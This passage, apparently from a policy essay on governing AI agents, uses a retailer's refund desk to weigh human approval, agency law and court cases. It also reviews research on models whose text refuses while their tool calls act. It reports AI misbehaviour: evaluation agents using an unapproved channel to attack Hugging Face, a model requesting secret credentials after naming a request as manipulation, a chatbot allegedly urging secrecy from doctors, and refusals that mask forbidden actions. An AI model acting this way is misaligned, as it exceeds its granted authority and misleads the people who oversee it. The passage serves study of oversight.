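The 0.8 per cent is still about 8,000 calls in the sample, and it averages very different kinds of work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and 50 edits to one file count as 50 calls. When Deployment C approves a refund, one of its two calls sends out money that the retailer may not get back, so the average is of little use to it.

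Claude Code users relied less on step-by-step approval as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the program act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the program stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when necessary.

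That is plausible, but Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. The program also asks for approval by default, so some of the change is just people adjusting a setting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the program was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions people caught or missed. In the data from other companies, humans had some involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

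Anthropic concludes that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The argument still has some force when approvers are as rushed as the refund clerk. But the evidence for it comes mostly from programming, where a user can test and review the code before releasing it. Nobody can test a refund before paying it, and Anthropic accepts that trust may develop differently where checking the output takes more effort.

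The study measures one company's products and uses that company's own model as the judge. Outsiders can't repeat it because the conversations are private. Its data end in early 2026. Anthropic has since published a report on about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but it covers only Claude Code.

### What agency law offers, and where it strains

Long before computers, courts had to decide what happens when one person acts for another. The law of agency deals with a principal, who grants authority, an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf, and the outsiders with whom the agent deals. (An "agent" in this sense is a person or a company, not software.)

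Agency law's most useful distinction for a deployer is between actual and apparent authority. Suppose a manager tells Maria, who works at a retailer's refund desk, not to refund more than $100, and Maria refunds $150. She had no actual authority for the extra $50, but because the retailer put her at that desk, a customer could reasonably believe she did. In general the law protects that belief, so the retailer has to honour the refund and take up the matter with Maria. If the manager finds out and lets the payment stand, that may count as ratification, which is approval after the fact.

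A customer can't see a limit written in a model's instructions, just as they can't see a manager's private instruction to an employee. A retailer would therefore be unwise to assume that it can recover an overpayment from a customer by citing that limit.

The analogy is weaker when something goes wrong between principal and agent. Maria owes her employer loyalty and reasonable care. If she ignores the limit she may have to repay the money or lose her job, and if she steals she may go to prison. These consequences give her a reason to stay within her authority. Software has no money, job or liberty to lose, and nobody can sue or punish it. The whole loss falls on the people and companies around it, and the law has to assign it to the user, the deployer or the developer. Agency also normally begins with the agent's consent to act for the principal, which software can't give in any legal sense.

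Ibrahim and Li borrow a similar structure from contract law, in which a delegator hands over a duty, a delegate performs it, and an obligee is entitled to the performance. At the refund desk these would be the retailer, Deployment C and the customer. The rule that delegators usually remain responsible for a duty carries over well, so the retailer can't escape a refund it owes because C refused to pay it. But the structure also needs a delegate who can be held responsible. For software, the "contract" is just a set of conditions that an access system checks. These conditions can prevent an unauthorised payment, but they don't compensate anyone for one they wrongly allow.

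### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American dispute over agents in users' accounts concerns Comet, a Perplexity web browser whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let Perplexity collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. It also accused Perplexity of deliberately evading Amazon's attempts to identify the agent. A few days later, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to block a tool that does not look at Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

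Precedent seemed to favour Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly given that company their passwords. In March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from using its agent on Amazon while the case continued.

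The way Comet works leaves room for argument about whether the user or Perplexity is acting. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court's description in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reported. On that analogy, Perplexity would be the one gaining access, much as Power Ventures was.

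On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit disagreed and lifted the ban. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person", and concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute had filed a brief against that interpretation, as it notes in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

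The ruling covers only "access" under the federal act and a similar Californian law, on the facts before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, suggests that Amazon might try to hold users responsible if they are the ones who gain access. He also expects courts to look closely at how each software provider helps users, since a provider that does enough could become the legally relevant actor.

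Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling against the ban on Perplexity's assistant (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Amazon then pursued an amended lawsuit. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's own employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That kind of claim could succeed even if the assistant is only the user's tool. By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

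Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an account holder may use an agent. If the platform decides, it can protect its security, but it can also shut out agents that threaten its business, which reduces investment in agents. If the user decides, some of the risks fall on the platform and its other customers. Zhang and Xu prefer a conditional right. A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met standards that include explicit permission from the user, a way to revoke that permission, and auditable records. Their case rests on an economic model with illustrative numbers, and the effect of such a right would depend heavily on who wrote the standards.

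The retailer could find itself in Amazon's position in the same kind of dispute. A customer's own agent might log into her account, report the cracked kettle and ask Deployment C for the $60. The retailer can allow or forbid this in its terms, but it may not be able to tell whether the customer or her agent wrote the complaint unless the agent identifies itself.

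## The argument for governing agents differently

Most people would put tighter limits on software that pays refunds than on a chatbot that explains the returns policy. A regulator needs to justify that instinct, because rules for agents cost money to follow, and a reason that holds for refunds may not hold for hospitals or airlines. The usual argument for limiting agents more tightly has four premises.

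1. With an output-only system, a person stands between the output and its effect.
2. That person catches a useful share of the errors.
3. An agent removes or weakens this check, and it acts faster and more often than a person would.
4. Nobody can undo some of the effects.

A deployer must therefore set controls before an agent acts and plan how to repair its errors afterwards. The controls replace the person who used to catch the errors, and the repairs address those the controls miss. Where nobody can undo an effect, repair is of little use, so the deployer must rely almost entirely on the controls.

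The argument depends on the assumption that the person between an output-only system and any action taken on its output does something useful. Most objections to the argument are doubts about whether that person does. The argument doesn't require output-only systems to be harmless.

### What the clerk is worth

If the clerk in Deployment B catches a share c of the model's 20 wrong refunds a day, the retailer pays 20(1 − c) of them, at an average of $60 each. Deployment C has no clerk, so c is zero.

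| | Share caught (c) | Wrong refunds paid per day | Loss per day | Loss per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful clerk | 0.8 | 4 | $240 | $7,200 |
| B, hurried clerk | 0.1 | 18 | $1,080 | $32,400 |
| C, no clerk | 0 | 20 | $1,200 | $36,000 |

The careful clerk saves the retailer $960 a day compared with C, and the hurried clerk saves it $120. A vendor could truthfully sell both versions of B as "a drafting assistant with human approval", and a rule based on that description would treat them alike. The saving depends on c, which the description does not specify.

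These values of c are illustrative, and a deployer would have to measure its own. It would also have to check which errors the clerk misses. Suppose she catches 16 of the 20, but one of the four she misses is a $900 refund for a cooker. The day's loss is then $1,080 (three refunds of $60 and one of $900), the same as for the clerk who catches almost nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the model makes as many mistakes when it pays refunds as when it drafts them. That may be false, and a deployer would have to test it.

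### A customer who had nothing to check against

On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied within the week, but Air Canada refused his request.

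Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

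Moffatt read the answer and decided to buy the tickets, so a person did stand between the output and its effect. But a person is a poor check on a system if everything he knows about the matter comes from that system. Moffatt had only the answer, and to catch the error he would have had to compare one part of the website with another. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to do that. The refund clerk, by contrast, has the order record in front of her when she reads a draft.

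The case weakens the argument only slightly. The sum was small, money could correct the mistake, and a small-claims ruling carries little weight as precedent. The airline's liability also depended on Moffatt having lost something by relying on the answer. If Deployment A wrongly tells 20 customers a day that they qualify for a refund, a customer who bought the kettle because of that answer may have a claim, but one who already owned it and only hoped for a refund probably doesn't.

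The case does show that an output-only system needs a repair plan too. Air Canada's representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still fought the claim, and Moffatt waited another year for a ruling. A company whose chatbot misleads a customer needs a way to pay that customer and to find others who received the same answer.

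### When the conversation itself may do the harm

Moffatt at least read the chatbot's answer with his judgment intact. In lawsuits over companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, families allege that the conversations harmed the users, who would have to check the chatbot's answers.

The best-known case concerned Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to imitations of celebrities and fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he felt he was in love with one of its chatbots, and that the company neither told her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts (Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026)).

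In May 2025 the court allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, according to the technology consultancy Thoughtworks. The parties settled the case in January 2026, along with four others, on terms that were not immediately available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court never decided whether the company was liable, so Garcia's allegations remain unproven. The case also can't establish how often such harm occurs or how much of it chatbots cause.

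Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. On 2 December it announced that it had agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million, subject to a judge's approval at a hearing the following Monday (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Other private lawsuits and investigations by US states were continuing.

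None of this required a tool call, and death is irreversible. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that these cases call for rules on companion chatbots, which are compatible with further rules for agents. But anyone who makes that reply accepts that output-only systems sometimes need controls in advance too. Character.AI came to the same view in autumn 2025, when it announced it would stop under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

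### Reliable systems and inattentive reviewers

People also defer to machines even when they could check them. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machinery, have long warned that the more reliable a system is, the less people practise the skills they would need if it failed. So c can fall as the model improves. Suppose a better model halves the wrong refunds from 20 a day to 10, and the clerk, seeing fewer mistakes, now catches 60 per cent of them instead of 80. The retailer still pays four wrong refunds a day.

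In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to map where such problems would arise when agents enter ordinary jobs. They had a language model write 8,356 short scenarios of what could go wrong in 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. The model also labelled each scenario by severity and by whether the agent supported or replaced a worker. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of 450 scenarios from their own occupations, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5.

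Erroneous actions, in which an agent misreads data, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly, were the largest category, with 30.6 per cent of scenarios. The model had rated 88 per cent of these as high or critical in severity, and in about 69 per cent a worker was still involved. The gradual loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee the agent came next, with 21.3 per cent. In 97 per cent of those scenarios the agent was supporting a worker, though most had only limited severity. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the worst risks cluster where people interpret and act on an agent's output.

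For the refund desk, this would mean worrying about B at least as much as C. But the result depends on how severe a scenario must be to count as among the "worst". Only about 3 per cent of the erroneous actions, or roughly 75 scenarios, were rated critical, the top rating. Operational failures, such as a breakdown in a company's service, were a much smaller category but included roughly 155 critical scenarios, and 83 per cent of that category came from agents that had replaced the worker. Someone who cares mainly about disasters may therefore still worry more about C, even though a count of serious scenarios gives more reason to worry about B.

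The numbers also can't be used as real accident rates. La Malfa and colleagues warn that the shares describe only their collection of scenarios and may reflect the model and prompt they used. The prompt told the model to consider human interaction as one of three sources of risk, so we would expect human interaction to feature heavily. The study doesn't measure how many errors workers catch. Its evidence against the second premise is that workers found the scenarios plausible, which gives some support but is far from enough to show that c is usually low.

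La Malfa and colleagues' practical advice is better than their percentages. They would govern agents that replace workers separately from agents that support them. Where an agent replaces a worker, they recommend firm technical limits, audit trails and incident plans. Where it supports one, they recommend a protected right to override the agent, regular tests of the worker's skills, and work arranged so that people do more than approve recommendations. A retailer that followed this advice would have different rules for B and C, but B's would not be lighter in every respect.

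### Whether the domain matters more than agency

Another objection is that regulators should focus more on what a system is for than on whether it acts. The voucher agent acts entirely by itself but can do very little harm because it has a limit of $100 a day. A chatbot that discusses medicines can do a great deal of harm even though it has no tools.

In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan, which no doctor had approved, for her to come off her seizure medicine, and that she died about two days after her last dose (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). They also allege that it urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. If so, it made the people best placed to catch the error less likely to see the plan. The allegations are unproven,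 and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court. It told reporters that it had since discontinued the model she used.

The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI should have barred its models from giving prescription advice, much as its published rules bar them from reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user asks. Such a rule would restrict a subject without mentioning tools. The EU AI Act also classifies systems largely by what they are used for.

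One can put both considerations into the refund calculation:

expected harm per day = decisions × error rate × (1 − c) × average harm per uncaught error

The domain largely determines the last term, while agency affects the number of decisions and c. If the retailer replaces a careful clerk with Deployment C, the share of errors that gets through rises from 0.2 to 1, and the expected loss is five times as large. If it keeps the clerk but moves from $60 kettles to $900 cookers, the loss is 15 times as large, assuming everything else stays the same. The domain matters more in this example. Replacing the hurried clerk would raise the loss by only about 11 per cent.

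This is a good reason not to rank systems by agency alone, but a weaker reason to ignore agency. Rules about agency are useful partly because a deployer can often change how a system acts when it can't change the domain. A shop that sells cookers will have expensive refunds whatever software it uses, but it can decide whether a person approves them.

### Speed and number

The number of decisions in that formula isn't fixed either. Suppose someone writes a program that files 5,000 false claims overnight, each for a $60 kettle. If Deployment C accepts them all, the retailer loses $300,000 by morning. In Deployment B the drafts wait in the queue, and a clerk who normally handles 1,000 a day will probably notice the backlog before she reads any of them. So even a clerk who never spots an individual error slows the payments, an effect that isn't included in c. However, a daily limit in the payment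 software would also slow them, without a clerk.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents used an unapproved communication channel, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thoughtworks points out that some safeguards were off or ineffective and that some tasks encouraged the agents to look for another route, so the incident is poor evidence of how often ordinary agents misbehave. It is better evidence for the third premise's claim about speed and number, because the agents shared credentials and coordinated their work, and there were far too many for anyone to supervise one action at a time. Thoughtworks concludes that controls must be placed where the agent can't rewrite them.

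Chatbots also operate at a huge scale. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If one in 100,000 of them came to harm by following a bad answer, a rate invented here for illustration, that would be 3,000 people a week, so even a low rate can mean many people harmed. But each of those people decides separately whether to follow the answer, and some will ask a doctor first. The 5,000 refunds go out without anyone deciding on each one. The third premise therefore holds, as long as it doesn't mean that only agents can do harm in large numbers.

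### Where to draw a line through a scale

Deployments also differ by degree, so dividing them into assistants and agents looks crude. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose a scale based on how much of the program the model controls, whereas the five levels in the previous section are based on the user's role. The refund examples below do not come from their paper.

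| Level | What the model determines | Example at a refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It explains the refund policy |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It sorts a complaint as "damaged", and a fixed rule pays |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | It fills in the amount on a refund request |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | It searches by name when an order number fails, then requests a refund |
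| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own program to reach the payment system |

The scale is more informative than the word "agent", but it is a poor guide to consequences. The router in the second row can pay out money with nobody watching. Deployments B and C could both be multi-step agents, so a regulator who used only the scale would overlook the clerk.

La Malfa and colleagues likewise accept that their distinction between supporting a worker and replacing one simplifies a continuum. Many real tasks are partly automated, or have someone watching only some of the time.

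A dividing line can still be useful. Speed limits draw a line through a continuous quantity, and drivers manage with them. The line only has to fall in a sensible place, and the argument's premises suggest sorting actions by whether their effects can occur before somebody able to recognise the error has had a chance to stop it. One product can therefore take actions on both sides of the line. If the clerk in B has no time to read the drafts, her payments fall on the same side as C's.

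### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that agents at the top of their scale should not be built. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They reviewed research and product marketing to assess how benefits and risks change as a system gains autonomy, considering values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks, such as false information, exist at every level, but risks to privacy, security and safety grow as people give up control.

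The jump to the top level matters most for security. At the lower levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code could open routes that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from full autonomy to outweigh this risk, and prefer systems that leave people some control. They think people should also keep some control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, even though its supporters hope it will help with problems such as climate change and hunger.

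To show the value of human control, they cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only when they compared different warning systems. The example is a good one, but it doesn't quite fit that purpose. The computers displayed a warning and left the response to people, so this was an output-only system with very high stakes. The human check worked because people could consult other instruments, which Moffatt could not do.

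How much the proposal would forbid depends on which of its descriptions one uses. The top level of its scale is a model that creates and executes new code, which includes coding products that users evidently find beneficial. The stricter wording would permit a coding agent in a sandbox it can't leave, because the agent would still be acting within predefined constraints. This wording is easier to defend, and it makes the proposal an extension of the argument for governing agents differently, in which deployers shouldn't deploy an agent unless they can set controls that it can't override.

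The argument's weak point is its evidence. Mitchell and colleagues reason about how risks would grow with autonomy and give examples, but they don't count accidents at each level of autonomy. Their ranking is plausible when the tools and the task stay the same, but it can fail across tasks. A code-writing agent in a sealed sandbox, for example, is probably safer than a less autonomous router connected to a bank account.

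### Whether output-only limits can last

If acting is the source of the extra risk, the obvious remedy is to let powerful systems produce output but not act on it. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something close to this in 2011 and 2012 under the name "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best, but the tool then displays a summary of the calculation, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that a very capable AI in tool mode could be extraordinarily useful and far safer.

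Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that the restriction would not last, because systems that act are more useful. Part of his argument is economic: when one step in a process gets faster, the slower steps limit the speed of the whole. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. At the refund desk, the clerk has about 29 seconds for each draft. If the model takes one second, making it instantaneous would save about 3 per cent of the time, while removing the clerk would save about 97 per cent.

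Wages have the same effect. Suppose the clerk costs $20 an hour, or $160 a day. She pays for herself if she catches more than about 13 per cent of the 20 wrong refunds, so the careful clerk is well worth her wage and the hurried one loses the retailer $40 a day. If a better model then makes only two wrong refunds a day, even the careful clerk prevents an average loss of just $96, and the retailer saves money by letting her go. Its sums would be correct, but it would have removed the person who might have noticed the 5,000 false claims.

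Gwern describes a similar change in chess. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to look for blunders. By around 2007, mistakes by the human partners, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. Past that point, the human check does more harm than good. Chess is unusually favourable to the machine, though, because the rules are fixed and the result is never in dispute, whereas an agent handling refunds has to deal with exceptions to the policy and customers who lie.

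Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to examine or which experiment to run will learn more than one that can't. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can do. This argument is persuasive for research and training, but it is less relevant to how a company deploys a finished model. Deployments B and C use the same model, and disconnecting it from the payment system doesn't make it worse at reading complaints. It would get worse if the retailer also took away the order lookup, so how much a restriction reduces performance depends on which tool it removes.

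Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example, is less passive than it looks. Gwern notes that so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic it reports on. Drivers are free to take another road, but if few do, the directions have much the same effect as commands.

Events since 2016 fit the economic half of the reply. In Stein's data on public tools, the share of use that went to tools for taking action more than doubled between late 2024 and early 2026. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Gwern allowed that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, and a company may well keep a person involved where one error could ruin the company.

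A rule requiring human approval is hard for a regulator to enforce because companies must keep paying for review that they have a growing reason to drop. They can follow the rule without careful review by keeping the clerk and giving her more drafts than she can check carefully. A limit in the payment software is easier to keep because it needs no wages and, unlike the clerk's attention, doesn't weaken as the model improves.

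## Whether safe answers predict safe actions

Suppose the retailer has run Deployment A for six months, and it has reliably told customers when the refund policy does not cover them. A manager now wants to connect the same model to the payment system, which would turn A into Deployment C. She proposes to skip new tests because the model hasn't changed. Her plan is sound only if a model that tells customers they don't qualify for a refund will also refuse to issue one when it has access to the payment system.

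By 2024, researchers had reason to doubt that safe answers predict safe actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) recounts two early results. Kumar and colleagues found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. AgentHarm, a set of tests for agents, found leading models "surprisingly compliant" with harmful instructions. Those models are now old, but the results prompted more careful comparisons.

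### What the two kinds of test measure

A refusal test in chat sends the model requests that it should decline and counts how many it declines. A tool-call test gives the model tools, usually simulated ones, and records every call the model requests, including the inputs. Ordinary software can then compare those calls with a list of forbidden ones.

The results can conflict. Suppose a customer asks for a second refund on the cracked kettle, which the policy forbids. C can agree or refuse in its reply, and it may or may not submit a refund request, so there are four possible outcomes.

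| | C requests no refund | C requests the refund |
|---|---|---|
| The reply declines | Correct | The retailer pays $60 while telling the customer that it won't |
| The reply agrees | The customer waits for money that never comes | The retailer pays $60 and confirms it |

A test that reads only replies would pass both outcomes in the first row.

Li and Zhao explain in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) why the two tests need different standards. In chat, the harm is in the text, so a model can learn to recognise it. An action does harm when it exceeds the authority someone granted, and the text of the action may not reveal this. A request to refund $60 on order 4471 looks the same whether it is the first refund or the second, so judging it requires the order history and the policy.

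### Refusals that came with forbidden calls

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira ran tool-call tests on three American models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and three Chinese ones (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). They placed each model in six settings (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure) with four or five simulated tools. Each setting had seven requests for things the model should not do and two legitimate requests.

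The developer's instructions also varied. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced version also told it to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain any refusal. The tool-encouraging version told it to call tools first and often. With repetitions and other variations, this produced 17,420 usable runs.

A run is a "GAP" case if the model's final reply refuses the request and reveals none of the personal data planted in the test, but the model attempted at least one forbidden tool call. Under the safety-reinforced instructions, 219 runs were GAP cases, including some from every model. That is about 5 per cent of the roughly 4,500 runs in which a model received those instructions and an improper request. The model attempted one forbidden call in 167 of the GAP cases and two in the other 52. Nearly half of the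 219 came from the legal setting.

A deployer that monitors its agent by reading replies needs to know what share of refusals came with a forbidden call. Under the safety-reinforced instructions, this share ranged from 1.0 per cent for Claude to 31.3 per cent for DeepSeek. It was highest for GPT-5.2 under the tool-encouraging instructions, at 79.3 per cent (211 of 266 refusals).

More often, the model made a forbidden call without refusing. Under neutral instructions, five of the six models attempted one in 67 to 79 per cent of the runs with improper requests. Claude attempted one in only 20 per cent, mainly because it used no tools in 74 per cent of those runs. When it did use a tool, it performed little better than the others. A refund agent that never called the payment tool would also get a perfect safety score, but it would issue no refunds.

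The safety-reinforced instructions helped every model. The share of GPT-5.2 runs with a forbidden call fell from 69 to 27 per cent. This is a large benefit from a few sentences, but it also means a test result applies only to the instructions used in the test.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested runtime rules, which ordinary software enforces while the agent works. The rules blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. They had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points. They did reduce leaks. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call and then revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model.

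It matters more to the retailer that the rules blocked the calls than that the models kept attempting them, because a payment limit can protect the money without changing the model's behaviour. But the deployer can't omit the limit on the assumption that the model won't try to exceed it. In its written reasoning during one run, Claude identified a request as manipulation, then concluded that the tools' access controls would determine what was allowed. It then requested four secret credentials. The runtime rules blocked all four requests, which would otherwise have succeeded.

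Some of the 219 cases are less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final reply, which comes after the tool calls, so a model that looked up a patient's record and then declined to reveal it counts as a GAP case. In most settings they also applied a strict standard, counting any call to a tool that could reach sensitive data as forbidden. A late refusal offers less protection when an agent issues refunds, because it doesn't reverse a payment already made.

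### The same request with and without tools

*Mind the GAP* scored text and tool calls from the same run, so it can't establish whether a model that passed its tests as an assistant would also pass as an agent. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Behavior Beyond Text*, using 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each underlying request had three versions, one for a chat without tools, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools under more pressing wording. Software checked the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions, such as placing a trade without the required approval.

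They then took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call once the model had tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those refused, unsafe call with tools | Of those refused, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
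| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The often-quoted 66 per cent is the result for one model, Qwen, under pressure, and it is a share of only the requests that Qwen refused in chat. Qwen refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests, and about 190 of those 289 led to an unsafe call. That is 49 per cent of all 384 requests.

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, so a buyer comparing only their chat scores would have thought them equally safe. With tools and ordinary wording, Qwen failed more than twice as often as Llama. Command R's low failure rate overstates its safety. It called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe, and it used tools for only 40 per cent of the benign requests.

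Gupta and colleagues also examined the long lists of numbers that language models use to represent a prompt. They averaged these numbers separately for harmful and benign chat requests, and used the difference between the two averages to calculate a "refusal signal" for any new prompt. The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and showed no clear change in Llama. In all five, if one picked a safe run and a run with unsafe calls at random, the unsafe run would have the weaker signal 76 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

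The weaker signal is at best part of the explanation for the unsafe calls. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its level in chat, between 13 and 34 per cent of the unsafe calls disappeared in four models. In Gemma, 90 per cent disappeared, though it had made few to begin with. When an unsafe call disappeared, the model had usually stopped calling a tool at all instead of making a safer call.

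Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts for models with tools mention the tools and their chat prompts don't, so the wording may account for some of the difference. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the user's request identical and added only a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and the tools' specifications. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 58 per cent to 3 per cent. These figures measure refusals rather than harmful calls, so they aren't directly comparable with Qwen's 66 per cent. But the fall suggests that the wording of the request probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

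### Evidence that some safety carries over

Training a model to refuse in words can also change how it uses tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages and trained them further on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests, with no tool calls in the training. In three of the models, the share of harmful test requests that led to a tool call fell by about 20, 55 and 62 percentage points. Those three still used the tool for at least 94.9 per cent of benign requests.

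This is good evidence that words and actions are connected, but it doesn't justify relying on the connection. The other four models lost some or all of their ability to use the tool properly, and Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once. Before the extra training, 33.6 per cent of the harmful tool calls across the seven models came with a written refusal.

They also found the opposite mismatch. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8 per cent of harmful requests, but on another 59.5 per cent it gave a harmful answer without calling the tool. It would have ranked as the safest of the seven models on a test that counted only tool calls.

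The software around a model can also change how often it complies with harmful requests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models on their own with the same models inside several agent systems for scientific research. GPT-5.2 complied with 2 per cent of direct harmful requests on its own, and with 20, 24 and 72 per cent inside three of the systems. A fourth system, STELLA, left compliance unchanged or slightly lower for all four models tested. Adding tools therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, but a deployer can't know in advance whether it will.

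All these papers are preprints, published before formal peer review. The experiments on the models' internals needed open models, most of them small. Most of the tools were simulated. The requests were mainly attempts at misuse, whereas many of the retailer's 20 wrong refunds a day would be mistakes about honest requests. The papers give strong reasons to retest, but their percentages don't predict how often a refund agent would issue a wrong refund.

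### Whether newer models close the gap

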